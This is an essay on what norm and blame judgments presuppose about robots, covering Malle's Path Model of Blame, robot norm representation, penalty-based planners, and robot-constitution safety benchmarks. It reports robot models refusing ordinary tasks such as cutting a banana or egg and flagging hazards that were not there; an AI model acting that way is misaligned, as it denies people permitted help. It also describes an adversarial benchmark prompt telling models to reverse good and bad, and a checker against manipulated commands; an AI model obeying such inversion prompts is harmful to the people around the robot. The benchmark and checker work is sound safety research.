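# The capacities that norms and blame presuppose in robots

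## Norm judgments and blame judgments about robots

People make moral judgments about what robots may, must or must not do, and some people blame a robot when it does something it should not have done. Psychologists study these judgments by having participants read a short story about a robot in a difficult situation and judge whether a certain action would be permissible. Participants then learn what the robot did and rate how much blame it deserves. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) reported the first comparison of such judgments about human and robot agents, from two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Philosophers have asked whether a robot is the kind of thing that can follow a norm or deserve blame.

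In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, a study of moral judgments in Japan and the United States, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) argued that imposing a norm on a robot presupposes that the robot can follow it, and that blaming the robot presupposes further capacities.

A hypothetical hospital robot carries medicines and samples between the pharmacy and the wards. Staff have told it to stay out of isolation rooms for contagious patients. While rounding a corner, it accidentally bumps into a patient. Weeks later, a patient in an isolation room urgently needs a drug the robot is carrying, and no nurse is free to take it from the door. The robot can either break the rule by entering or leave the urgent delivery undone. This is a moral dilemma because every available action, including doing nothing, violates some norm.

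A norm is a shared community standard that permits, requires or forbids a kind of action. Westra and Andrews give a similar definition as the common understanding of social norms in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*. The handbook chapter *Norms* (2025) adds that people who keep or break a norm are sensitive to what others in the community believe and feel about it. The room rule, unlike a setting that one technician typed in on a whim, counts as a norm because the hospital's staff share it and expect one another, and the robot, to follow it.

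A norm judgment is a judgment that an action is permissible, obligatory or forbidden, and people usually make it before the agent acts. After an agent violates a norm, people make a blame judgment about how much fault the agent bears for the violation.

### Four classes of moral judgment

Psychologists have used "moral judgment" to mean judgments of how bad something is, whether it is acceptable, whether it is wrong, or how much blame someone deserves. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021) sorts these into four classes, which differ in what they are about and in how much information a person has to process to reach them.

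| Class | What it is about | Information it draws on | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | Anything | Behaviour, outcome | "It's bad that the patient got hurt." |
| Norm judgment | An intentional action, usually still to come | The action | "The robot must not go into isolation rooms." |
| Wrongness judgment | An intentional action already performed | The action, the agent's mental states | "It was wrong to go in." |
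| Blame judgment | An agent, for an intentional action or for unintentional behaviour and its outcome | Outcome, causes, intentionality, mental states, preventability | "The robot deserves some blame for the collision." |

The collision in the corridor was bad, but it would be odd to call it morally wrong. People reserve that phrase for intentional violations. When Malle drew 100 uses of "morally wrong" at random from a large corpus of American English, only one referred to arguably unintentional behaviour. But people also blame each other for accidents, sometimes heavily, so both the collision and the robot's choice in the dilemma can lead to blame, even though only the choice could be called morally wrong.

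Norm judgments also tend to be all-or-nothing, while blame comes in degrees. In Malle's account, a norm judgment presupposes an agent that can intentionally start the action or refrain from it, because the judgment works as an instruction.

The evidence that people distinguish all four classes of moral judgment is mixed. In one trolley experiment (a runaway train will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one), 65% of participants called diverting the train permissible. If "wrong" simply meant "not permissible", about 35% of the participants asked whether it was wrong should have said yes, but 49% did. But O'Hara and colleagues found nearly the same ratings whether they asked if a violation was wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy, and Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal found no mean differences in a similar comparison. Malle replies that these studies used rating scales for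 every question and asked about actions already performed, which pushes people to treat a question about permissibility as one about wrongness. He grants that nobody has yet run a comprehensive comparison. The distinction between norms and blame has somewhat better support. In recent experiments on dilemmas, blame varied with the justifications that participants granted to human and machine agents, but norm judgments did not.

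Moral blame is different from identifying a cause or assigning legal liability. Saying that a robot caused a bruise does not find fault with the robot, just as "blaming" a hurricane for four deaths does not find fault with the hurricane. Malle excludes this use of the word. Legal liability determines who must answer or pay under the law, and a court can make a hospital or a manufacturer pay for an injury without deciding that anyone, let alone the robot, was morally at fault.

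### The Path Model of Blame

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) present the Path Model of Blame, which sets out the questions people answer in reaching a blame judgment. They avoid the word "responsibility" because earlier researchers had used it to mean causing an event, having an obligation, acting intentionally, and blame itself.

The path to blame begins when someone notices that an event or outcome violated a norm. They then consider whether an agent caused it. If no agent did, people may be angry or sad, but there is nobody to blame. An agent that did cause it must also be morally eligible: the norm must apply to it because of its role or identity, and it must be able to understand and remember norms and adjust its behaviour to them. Infants are not morally eligible, and people blame them little or not at all.

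The next step in judging blame depends on whether the agent caused the event intentionally. People ordinarily consider an action intentional when the agent wants an outcome, has a belief about how to achieve it, intends to act, has the skill to carry out the action, and is aware of doing so.

If the violation was intentional, people consider the agent's reasons. Good reasons, such as self-defence, can justify the violation and reduce blame to a minimum, while selfish or vengeful reasons increase it.

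If the violation was unintentional, people consider whether the agent should have prevented it (obligation) and whether the agent could have prevented it (capacity), which together make up preventability. Capacity is both cognitive (foreseeing the event) and physical (being able to stop it). According to the model, people blame an agent for an accident only if they affirm or assume both obligation and capacity. They tend to consider obligation first because they can usually judge it from the agent's role alone, while capacity depends on what the agent knew and what means it had.

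The collision falls under this unintentional branch. A robot that runs into a patient violates an obvious norm, and it caused the event unless somebody shoved it. Eligibility is less certain. The norm against hurting patients surely applies to a machine that drives among them, but an onlooker may doubt that the robot understands any norm, and would then assign it little or no blame. If the onlooker sets that doubt aside, blame depends on whether the robot should have prevented the collision and could have done so, since it did not hit the patient on purpose. Its job obliges it to avoid hitting patients. Whether it had the capacity to do so depends on the details. If the patient stepped out of a doorway too close for any brake to help, there is no blame. There may be a good deal if the sensors detected the patient in time and the robot could have slowed down.

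Suppose that in the dilemma the robot takes the drug into the isolation room. It has violated the room rule, and the doubt about eligibility remains, but this time it went in on purpose, so the onlooker looks for its reasons. A patient's urgent need may well justify the entry. If the robot went in because the room offered a short cut to the lift, nothing justifies it and blame is high. If the robot had stayed outside while the patient waited, it would have violated the norm requiring urgent deliveries instead, and the same questions about reasons would apply.

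The questions have a default order, but people skip any they can already answer. For example, a witness who hears that the robot "failed to notice" the patient immediately learns that the collision was unintentional. The model does not specify whether people answer the questions through slow thought or within a second or two.

The researchers who proposed this order of questions tested it in their own laboratory. They gave participants brief descriptions of norm violations and let them ask about anything. Participants who knew only that something bad had happened mostly asked about causes. Once they knew that an agent had caused it, they asked about intention, and once they knew that the act was intentional, they asked about reasons. The pattern was weaker for unintentional events, where people often asked about preventability but also about background details and the involvement of others.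 In a second set of experiments, participants read, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people take to be an accident, and then received further information. They were slower to revise their blame when they learned of a reason Eric had for doing it, which implied that the act was intentional, than when they learned whether he could have prevented it. These results support the distinction between how people judge intentional and unintentional events, at least for human agents, but they do not show that people ask the same questions about a machine.

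A rival account would change what the fork means. Alicke proposed that people quickly evaluate a bad event, and that this evaluation influences what they conclude about causes and mental states, so that they look for information that confirms the blame they already feel. If he is right, an onlooker who is upset about the bruised patient may blame the robot first and, because of that, decide that it could have braked. Malle considers the evidence for this indirect and compatible with several other models. He helped develop the Path Model, so he is not a neutral judge, but he also concedes that people have much leeway in imagining what someone could have done or known.

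### The claim of Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz

With these distinctions in place, the argument of Komatsu and colleagues comes to four statements.

1. Imposing a norm on a robot presupposes that the robot can follow the norm.
2. Blaming a robot for an unintentional violation presupposes that the robot could have acted differently, in the sense that it could have prevented the violation.
3. Blaming a robot for an intentional violation presupposes that the robot can weigh conflicting reasons and make an autonomous choice that is justified.
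4. In 2021 the ability to follow norms was within reach of emerging robots. Elements of the other capacities existed in some robots, but as a set they were not available.

Weighing reasons here means comparing the strength of conflicting reasons in the particular case and acting on the result. An autonomous choice is the agent's own and not under another's control, though accounts differ on what makes a choice autonomous.

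The statement about unintentional violations covers only the capacity half of the unintentional branch. It reasonably leaves out obligation, which depends on the robot's job and not on what the robot can do. The delivery robot had the obligation from the day the hospital sent it into the corridors, but whether it could have braked depends on its sensors, software and wheels.

The statement about intentional violations matches its branch less closely. In the Path Model, people ask what the agent's reasons were and whether they justified the action, so the agent must at least be able to act for reasons. The conflict between reasons comes from the dilemma that Komatsu and colleagues give as an example. If a robot cut through the isolation room to save time without considering the rule, it would have acted for a reason without weighing anything, and the intentional branch would still lead to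 blame. Autonomy, which does not appear on the branch, comes from a separate study of free will and blame by Monroe, Dillon and Malle that Komatsu and colleagues cite at this point. The word "justified" also needs a charitable reading. Justified choices draw the least blame, so blame can hardly presuppose that the robot's choice *was* justified. The requirement must be that the robot can make choices that reasons may or may not justify.

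Moral eligibility explains why blame should presuppose more than norms do. To be eligible for blame, an agent must be able to understand norms and adjust to them. This condition comes before the path to blame forks, so a robot that cannot follow norms is ineligible on both branches, while a robot that can follow them must still meet the remaining conditions on one branch.

One view of norms challenges this separation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* entry, Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood hold that the function of norms is to make people accountable to each other, which puts them in a position to praise and blame. If so, a hospital that truly subjects its robot to the room rule also opens the robot to blame, and the norm presupposes whatever blame presupposes. Komatsu and colleagues can answer that telling an agent what to do is separable from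 holding it to account, so a ward can give a robot rules and hold only the people who run it accountable. That answer seems right for the delivery robot, though the room rule then amounts to less for the robot than for a nurse, who can be held to account under it.

Two of the three authors, Malle and Scheutz, had earlier set a lower standard for choice in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015). They thought norm mastery, which they described as knowing which norms apply in which context, learning new ones, and ordering them with some flexibility, was already within reach of the AI of the time in a manageable setting such as home care for the elderly. They also wrote that a robot which uses knowledge about the world to guide its actions towards its goals "effectively displays" the capacity for choice and intentional action. The signs of reasoned choice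 they listed are ordinary steps of decision making: representing the problem, searching for information, weighing values and probabilities, and settling on a course of action. They added that blame could regulate a robot's behaviour only if the robot could learn from it and take it into account in its next choice. The 2021 paper is more reserved about which capacities robots have. The two positions are compatible if a robot can display a capacity to onlookers without having it.

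### Two readings of "presuppose"

The claim that blame presupposes a capacity can be psychological, meaning that people who blame a robot assume it has the capacity, or normative, meaning that the blame is apt only if the robot really has it. Surveys and experiments provide evidence about the psychological claim. Assessing the normative claim requires an argument about what blame is and when an agent deserves it, as well as facts about the robot.

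Komatsu and colleagues move between the two readings. They introduce their claim in the psychological sense, as one about the assumptions people make. Then they assess what robots can actually do, and cite work by Bell, Licato and Bringsjord on consciousness and control in moral robots to support the statement that robots lack the capacities for blame. They mention that several scholars have taken the normative position that robots are not proper targets of blame, but say the important question is how willing ordinary people are to blame a robot. Their experiments address that question. More participants refused to judge the robot when asked about blame than when asked about norms, as one would expect on the psychological reading.

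In a psychological study of free will and blame described by Brown University (2014), 197 online volunteers each read about one of five agents: an ordinary human, a human whose thoughts could not control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain, an artificial intelligence in a human body, or an advanced robot. They rated how much blame the agent deserved for seven transgressions, then answered questions about its capacities. The best predictors of blame were the ability to choose intentionally and freedom from others' control. Whether the agent had a soul predicted little. People blamed the ordinary human and the cyborg most, and the robot and the human without self-control least.

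The volunteers rated blame first, so someone with Alicke's view could say that they credited an agent with choice to fit the blame they had already given. *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For* (Monroe, Brady and Malle, 2016) provides a better test because its experiments varied the assumptions themselves. In one experiment with 1,080 participants, some reworded statements claiming that brain activity determines all behaviour. Their agreement with "I have free will" averaged 67 on a scale to 100, against 83 in the control group, yet those who judged a thief blamed him as much as the control group did. Another experiment varied how much capacity for choice a particular agent seemed to have, and blame changed strongly with it. So when people blame an agent, they assume something about that agent's ability to choose, and their general opinions on free will make little difference.

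Whether visitors to the hospital blame the delivery robot does not settle the normative question of whether it deserves blame. Philosophers who debate free will usually mean moral responsibility in what the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the basic desert sense, in which an agent truly deserves praise or blame. The article *When Doctors and AI Interact* takes a position of this kind. It holds that a responsible agent must have been able to act differently and free to keep or break the rule, and that only humans have moral agency in this sense.

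The psychological and normative readings also differ in ordinary cases. Suppose a visitor blames the robot for the collision and assumes that it detected the patient, but its sensor had failed without warning. She makes the assumption that the psychological claim predicts, and her blame is misplaced according to the normative claim. Now suppose a nurse blames the robot while firmly believing that it could not have avoided the patient. She is a counterexample to the psychological claim but not to the normative one, because she may be blaming something that does not deserve it.

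## What a robot needs in order to follow a norm

According to Komatsu and colleagues, telling a robot to stay out of isolation rooms presupposes only that the robot can follow the rule. "Follow" can mean anything from never breaking a rule to regarding it as binding, and whether robots can follow rules depends largely on which meaning is intended.

### Conforming to a norm, following it and accepting it

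Suppose the hospital's delivery robot cannot enter isolation rooms because its wheels cannot climb their raised thresholds. Its behaviour conforms to the rule against entering those rooms, but so does that of a vending machine bolted to the corridor wall. The robot would still stay out if the staff dropped the rule.

A robot follows a norm when it represents the norm and the representation guides what it does. For example, a hospital robot may be able to drive into a contagious patient's room but stay out because it has a rule against entering stored in some usable form. If the staff lift the rule or move the contagious patients to another corridor, the robot's behaviour changes.

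Accepting a norm means treating it as a standard that one ought to meet whether or not anybody checks. A nurse may follow the room rule carefully because her colleagues expect her to, but if she thinks it is a pointless leftover from an old outbreak, she does not accept it in this sense.

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, require more of a robot than being guided by a stored rule. They count an instruction as a norm only if enough people in the community both follow it and demand that others follow it. Queuing for coffee is a norm, but taking milk in it is only a shared preference, because nobody insists that others do the same. An agent has a norm representation if it knows these two facts about the community, and it complies with the norm if it tries to follow the instruction because of them. By this standard, a robot programmed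 with "do not enter isolation rooms" does not follow the instruction *as* a norm, even though it is one in the hospital, because the robot would treat an arbitrary instruction from a technician in the same way.

Conforming to a norm and following it can look identical. To tell them apart, one can change or remove the instruction and see whether the behaviour changes. *LangForce* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a worded instruction into robot movements. The researchers trained one version with the instructions hidden, leaving it only the scene. Across 24 simulated tabletop tasks, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for a version that received the instructions. The test scenes resembled the training scenes so closely that the scene alone nearly determined what the robot should do. A robot that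 puts the cup where someone asked may therefore be responding almost entirely to the scene rather than to the request.

On the normative reading, imposing a norm on a robot requires that the robot can follow it, meaning that a stored rule can guide its behavior. Conforming to the norm is not enough. A hospital that relies on the threshold to keep the robot out has not imposed a norm on it, just as a farmer who puts up a fence has not imposed a norm on the sheep. Telling the robot to stay out makes sense only if the instruction can affect what it does.

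A robot need not accept a norm for people to impose it, because people routinely impose norms on those who do not accept them. A driver who finds a speed limit absurd is still subject to it. The room rule likewise applies to a robot that does not accept it, although there is reason to doubt that either the robot or the driver will comply when it is inconvenient. The staff can also impose the rule on a robot that does not know they demand it of one another, though that knowledge would help the robot in situations its instruction does not cover, such as when the ward has quietly stopped using the rule.

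### "Ought implies can"

The principle that "ought implies can" holds that an agent has an obligation to do something only if it is able to do it. Nobody can sensibly require a delivery robot without arms to turn patients over in bed. With O for "ought to", the principle reads:

O(A) → Can(A)

The room rule is a prohibition, so what the robot ought to do is *not* enter:

O(not enter) → Can(not enter)

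The robot at the threshold passes this test, since staying out is the only thing it can do. So the principle alone does not explain why telling it to stay out is pointless.

According to Malle, norm judgments presuppose an agent that can intentionally initiate or avoid the action. This explains why a robot kept out of a room by a threshold is not following a norm. The threshold keeps the robot out whatever its aims, so it does not avoid the room intentionally. A norm against entering requires an agent that can either enter or stay out, and whose aims determine which it does. Malle does not present this as an experimental result. People also shout at printers, so the claim that they assume this ability whenever they tell a machine what to do would need separate evidence.

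Philosophers dispute whether "ought" implies "can". A man who has gambled away the money he owes cannot repay it by Friday, yet it seems natural to say that he still ought to. A common reply is that he could have repaid it earlier and caused his own inability. The dispute matters little for rules that staff give a robot in advance, because even someone who thinks the gambler still ought to pay would see no point in a rule the robot could never have kept.

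If imposing a norm on a robot assumes that the robot can either follow or break it, then it assumes something close to the ability to have acted differently, which Komatsu and colleagues think only blame presupposes. Suppose that at noon the robot can either enter the room or stay out. If it enters a minute later and nothing has interfered with it, it could have stayed out, in at least one ordinary sense of "could have". Whoever imposed the rule at noon assumed the robot had that ability. The contrast between norms and blame is therefore narrower than their claim suggests.

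Norms and blame still presuppose somewhat different abilities. A rule against hitting patients presupposes that the robot can generally avoid them, as it can if its sensors and brakes work. Blame for a collision presupposes that the robot could have avoided that particular patient in those circumstances. The rule can therefore stay in force even if a few collisions were unavoidable. Blame for an intentional violation also presupposes that the robot can weigh reasons and choose autonomously, and a robot may be able to comply with a rule or violate it without being able to do either.

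There is some evidence that people apply similar norms to humans and machines but blame them differently. In experiments reported in *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, participants read about a missile strike that would kill terrorists who were planning a suicide bombing but would endanger a child. A human pilot, an artificial intelligence or an autonomous drone had to decide whether to launch. In two of the experiments, before learning the decision, participants rated the extent to which the agent should launch. The averages were 83% for the pilot, 83% for the AI and 80% for the drone, with no statistically reliable difference. But participants blamed the pilot more than the AI for cancelling the strike and less for launching it. The researchers' best explanation is that participants saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that had approved the strike, which gave him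 a justification for launching that the machine lacked.

### The abilities that make up norm-following

A robot that follows the room rule has to store it in a form the rest of its software can use. An obvious choice is a conditional, C → 𝔻(A), meaning "if the context is C, then action A has status 𝔻", where 𝔻 is forbidden, permitted or required. The problem is that standard logic counts a conditional as true whenever its first part is false, so in an ordinary ward, "if this is an isolation room, entry is forbidden" and "if this is an isolation room, entry is required" would both be true.

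Malle and colleagues suggest writing 𝔻(A, C) instead, a relation between an action and a context whose value runs from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed). With invented numbers, part of the delivery robot's store of norms might look like this:

| Action | Context | Value | In words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enter | Isolation room | 0.05 | Forbidden |
| Stop in the doorway | Staff kitchen at lunchtime | 0.3 | Frowned upon |
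| Enter | Staff kitchen | 0.5 | Permitted |
| Enter | Ordinary ward with a delivery due | 0.95 | Required |

The values represent how strongly the community demands something. In preliminary research, English speakers largely agreed on how to rank phrases such as "frowned upon" and "forbidden" by strength. This is slightly at odds with Malle's later observation that norm judgments tend to be all-or-nothing. Perhaps people state norms categorically but still sense that some matter more than others.

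One proposal also puts a confidence interval around each value to represent how prevalent the norm is. After a single remark from a porter, the robot's estimate for isolation rooms might be 0.2, with an interval from 0 to 0.5. After a sign and several reprimands, it might be 0.05, with an interval from 0 to 0.1. But the interval shows how sure the robot is, which is different from how prevalent the norm is. For example, everyone on a ward may know that half the staff ignore a certain rule.

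The robot must also recognise when it has reached an isolation room. Norms are specific to their contexts. When the researchers asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they mentioned belonged to only one scene. The robot could collect features (a sign, a trolley of gowns, an entry in the patient list) until one context is much more likely than the others, and then activate all the norms for that context. Or it could tie each norm to a single feature, so that the sign alone triggers the ban on entry. This takes less computation, but the robot will refuse to enter an empty room if someone forgot to take the sign down. In 2019 Malle and colleagues thought that machines could classify objects but could not yet recognise the relations that define a context, such as a person in a certain role doing a certain thing in a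 certain place. Models that answer questions about images have since made this much less of an obstacle.

Learning the rule from people is difficult. People learn norms from explicit instructions, from what others do and who gains or loses by it, and from approval and disapproval. Watching others is a poor way to learn a prohibition, because people who keep one usually do nothing that an observer could notice. In the hospital it would mislead the robot, since nurses go in and out of isolation rooms all day. A machine that uses inverse reinforcement learning observes others' behaviour and rewards and works out what they value. Malle and colleagues warn that such a machine in a classroom would conclude that the teacher was violating the students' norms. A machine that uses ordinary reinforcement learning tries things out and adjusts to reward and punishment, so it could learn the rule from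 a nurse's scolding only after it had entered an isolation room.

Their more basic objection to both methods is that the machine learns to follow human patterns of behaviour without acquiring any representation of a norm. It cannot tell whether the action it has learned to prefer reflects a norm, a habit or mere convenience, and it cannot notice that two norms conflict. Kasenberg and Scheutz developed algorithms that do extract explicit norms from observed behaviour. For the foreseeable future, however, Malle and colleagues recommended giving a robot a starting set of norms for its job and letting it extend and correct them through instruction, observation and questions.

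The stored norms then have to influence the robot's plans. In the scheme Malle and colleagues describe, a prescription creates a goal, a permission confirms a goal the robot already has, and a prohibition stops the robot from pursuing a goal if a step toward it or a result of it is forbidden. Checking every possible step against every norm would soon take too much computing. Malle and colleagues suggest either restricting the robot to a few contexts or having it compare a new goal only with its duties in the current context and ask a person if the goal is not among them.

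A planning algorithm that Kasenberg and Scheutz published in 2018 shows how this can work. It represents the robot's situation as a Markov decision process, with a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads to each possible next state. The norms are formulas in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, so the room rule becomes "always not in an isolation room". The planner looks for the course of action with the lowest total penalty for violations. The penalty is higher for stronger norms and longer violations.

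In a simplified version with invented numbers and no chance events, the robot must take a blood sample to the laboratory and can take a short cut through an isolation room with a back door. The short cut takes 40 seconds, 8 of them inside the room, while the corridor takes 70 seconds. The robot loses 1 point for every second of the delivery under a norm of prompt delivery, and 10 points for every second inside the room under the room rule.

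- Short cut: 40 × 1 + 8 × 10 = 120
- Corridor: 70 × 1 = 70

The robot takes the corridor. Without the room rule, the penalties would be 40 for the short cut and 70 for the corridor, and the robot would take the short cut, so the rule does guide its behaviour. Worryingly, though, if the rule's penalty were less than 3.75 points per second, the robot would drive through the isolation room with the rule still in force. Other penalties can outweigh a weighted prohibition, so somebody has to set its weight high enough.

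A program can use the same formula to detect violations. It can search a record of where the robot went for any moment inside an isolation room, and it can check a plan the same way before the robot moves. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, lists several systems that check beforehand. RoboGuard compares plans written by a language model with temporal rules for the current context. Safety Chip blocks proposed actions that break a rule and prompts the model again. RoboSafe also takes the robot's recent history into account, which matters for a rule such as "disinfect the wheels before going back to the ward".

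### Rules in plain language

In 2009, roboticists dismissed building the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics into a machine because the laws were in English and nobody knew how to program that. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall this objection in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* because language models have removed the difficulty. At Google DeepMind, they wrote and tested robot constitutions, which are lists of rules in ordinary language that engineers place at the start of a model's prompt.

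Most of the rules came from an automatic process. A model received a photograph of an ordinary home or office and proposed a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot or a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator added it. The model then wrote instructions that would be good or bad in that scene, along with rules to prevent the bad ones, for example that the robot must never point a running chainsaw at a living being. Another procedure merged the rules, leaving out any that repeated an earlier one or conflicted with it ethically.

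The researchers also had a model amend the rules. It generated a situation in which a rule gave the wrong result, rewrote the rule to cover that situation, and repeated the process. For example, Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which could stop a robot surgeon from performing a life-saving operation. An amendment about minimising harm allows the operation.

To test the constitutions, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of scenes and instructions with human judgments of whether each instruction was undesirable. A model received a scene, an instruction and a constitution, and had to say whether the instruction violated the constitution. The score is the percentage of answers that agreed with the human judgments, and guessing would get about half of them right. In a second, adversarial condition, the prompt told the model to reverse its sense of good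 and bad but to stick strictly to its constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Normal prompt | Adversarial prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Short "good person" constitution, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

With the normal prompt, the constitutions added little because the model already agreed with people in most cases, so a high score does not show that the written rules guided its answers. The adversarial condition gives better evidence of this, because there the model's own judgment of good and bad favors the opposite answers. The long constitution did much better than the short one in that condition, probably because a phrase like "good person" leaves the model to decide what is good. A rule such as "do not leave the fenced area"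 needs little interpretation. The comparison with no constitution is somewhat unfair, as Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge, because without one the model had to answer a vaguer question about whether the instruction was undesirable.

The models often failed because they misinterpreted their rules. In a live demonstration, one model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because it considered the egg a living thing, though the researchers point out that some people would agree. A hospital robot with the same weakness might refuse to carry a blood sample because its rules told it to avoid biological hazards. The benchmark scores measure judgments about instructions, so a robot could judge every instruction correctly and still move in the wrong way.

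### Knowing a rule and keeping it

The next version of the benchmark came closer to testing action. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used hospital injury reports to write 319 scenarios and asked models which injury was most likely. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 chose correctly 92.3% of the time on average. Another part of the test paired each of 164 images with a rule about the robot's body or task. For example, a model might be told that its robot could lift 10 kilograms with one arm and nothing over 20 kilograms, then asked to point to the objects the robot could safely lift. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of answers broke the rule by placing at least one point on a forbidden object. The best models had the most trouble with rules about what the gripper could hold.

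A model can state a rule correctly and still break it. In one example, the image showed a climbing rope with a glowing, smoking section. The model was told that the gripper must not touch anything hot from friction, and was asked to point to the items that met this rule. In its written reasoning, it identified the glowing section as the part to avoid, but then pointed at that section because it had misread the request as asking for items that broke the rule. Training on only 200 further examples, in which the model had to list every object and mark whether it satisfied the rule, brought the violation rate below that of all the major models in the comparison.

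Newer models do far better on tests of this kind. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2 in July 2026. It plans a robot's tasks and leaves the movements to a separate vision-language-action model. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe one test of whether models respect physical constraints when they reason about a task and another of whether they detect people nearby. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, gives the company's figures:

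| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting a person within 1 metre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

ER 1.6 had come out only in April. Hansen and Xu also report that the new model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was close and let it resume work once the area was clear, which is an example of following a rule in physical movement. The same release included a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, it tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe calls to the model that moves the robot, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is unsure.

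A model's score on questions is a poor guide to what it will do during a task. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) tested models on recognising household hazards in questions and on dealing with them while acting. Models that answered more than half of the questions correctly did disproportionately badly at removing the hazards, and models with higher question scores were only slightly better at it. An unattended stove was among the easier cases because it is easy to notice and turn off. Some models also reported hazards that were not there, and in the acting task they usually did nothing about those either.

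The model that produces the movements can also fail by missing the word "not". *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) introduces NegaBench, a simulated test with ten scenarios in which a robot has to complete a task while respecting an explicit exclusion, such as picking up a cup but not the red one. The vision-language-action model π0.5 succeeded in 2.60% of cases. The researchers then added a small set of trainable layers and used pictures and text to make the model handle a negative instruction, such as "not the red cup", more like a positive one that satisfies the same exclusion, such as "the blue cup". Success rose to 88.45% in simulation, and from 12.4% to 88.8% on real robots, with no loss on ordinary instructions. The low starting score shows that a model that carries out requests well may still ignore prohibitions, which matters for a robot in a hospital, where many rules are prohibitions.

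Some prohibitions leave a robot no permitted alternative, so it must simply refrain. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) treats this as a separate ability from following instructions, one that a robot needs when the context makes an otherwise harmless action dangerous. If placing a bottle becomes forbidden while a robot is holding it, the robot could comply by dropping the bottle, so it also needs to stop safely. The paper's method, SAFI, trains the robot to hold still at whatever stage it has reached when a task is prohibited, so that it keeps hold of the bottle, while its other skills remain intact. A delivery robot needs something similar if the staff turn a room into an isolation room when it is halfway through the door.

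A separate checking program can make up for some of these weaknesses. Sermanet and colleagues tried this with seven driving situations, such as a pedestrian in the road, assuming that an attacker had already manipulated the main model into giving a dangerous command. A second model checked the command against the camera images. It was right in five of the seven situations with no constitution or special prompting, and in all seven with an amended constitution of 24 rules. Seven cases are very few, but they show how a checker can stop a robot from carrying out a dangerous command from its main model.

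A robot with such a checker follows the rule as a whole system, even if the part that plans its route would ignore it. The checker represents the rule, applies it where the context calls for it, and lets the robot through once the staff change the rule, whereas a threshold only blocks the robot. Komatsu and colleagues were therefore right in 2021 to call this ability within reach. Whether a robot can follow a rule *as a norm*, in the stricter sense of Malle and colleagues, is a separate question. The tests of constitutions and physical constraints give the model its rules in words, and they do not measure whether it can distinguish a standard that the staff demand of one another from a setting that a technician typed in.

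## Unintentional violations and whether the robot could have prevented them

A robot can follow all of its rules and still hurt someone. The delivery robot may have a heavily weighted rule against hitting patients but still run into one who steps out from behind a linen trolley. Komatsu and colleagues hold that blaming the robot for such an accident presupposes that the robot could have prevented it. How demanding this presupposition is depends on what the robot would have had to do, and how long before the collision.

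### Obligation and capacity

Preventability has two parts, obligation and capacity, and psychologists have rarely studied obligation by itself. Malle and colleagues point out in their theory of blame that most experiments use stories in which the agent was plainly obligated to prevent the harm. The few studies that varied obligation found that it affects blame. Hamilton, for example, reported in 1986 that people higher up in a hierarchy have stronger obligations to prevent bad outcomes and receive more blame when those outcomes occur.

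From about age four, people blame an agent more for harm it foresaw or could have foreseen. They also consider whether the agent had the capacity to prevent it. People do not usually blame someone for obesity caused by a medical condition, but they may if a change of diet would have helped despite the condition. So a cause outside the agent's control does not rule out blame. A wet floor may explain why a robot skidded into a patient, but the robot could still have driven more slowly.

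Judgments of capacity are also easy to sway. In one study described by Malle and colleagues, participants blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the story drew attention to the precaution of putting on seat belts. After almost any collision, an onlooker can think of something the robot might have done differently, such as stopping at every corner. It helps to ask whether that option was reasonably available, not just whether someone can imagine it.

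For a machine, the cognitive and physical sides of capacity each have two parts that can fail separately:

- **Detecting the danger.** The sensors and the software behind them register the person, or at least the obstacle that might hide a person.
- **Foreseeing the harm.** The software predicts that the robot and the person may collide.
- **Having time.** The robot needs less time to react and stop than it has before the impact.
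- **Having an effective action.** Something the robot can do, such as braking, would in fact prevent the collision.

A robot's obligations can depend partly on its capacities. Malle and colleagues note that knowing about a risk can create an obligation to take special care. A robot that has recorded six near misses at one corner has more reason to slow down there than a robot on its first day.

### The pedestrian behind the truck

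Scheutz and Malle's *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* describes an autonomous car on a city street. A person crosses in front of it, hidden from its sensors by a parked truck until the car can no longer brake in time. If it swerves right, it will bounce off the parked cars and hit her anyway. There is open space on the left, but oncoming cars may be unable to brake, and the resulting crash could be worse. The paper uses this example to introduce moral dilemmas, but it is also a good test of preventability, because one can change a single detail and keep the rest the same.

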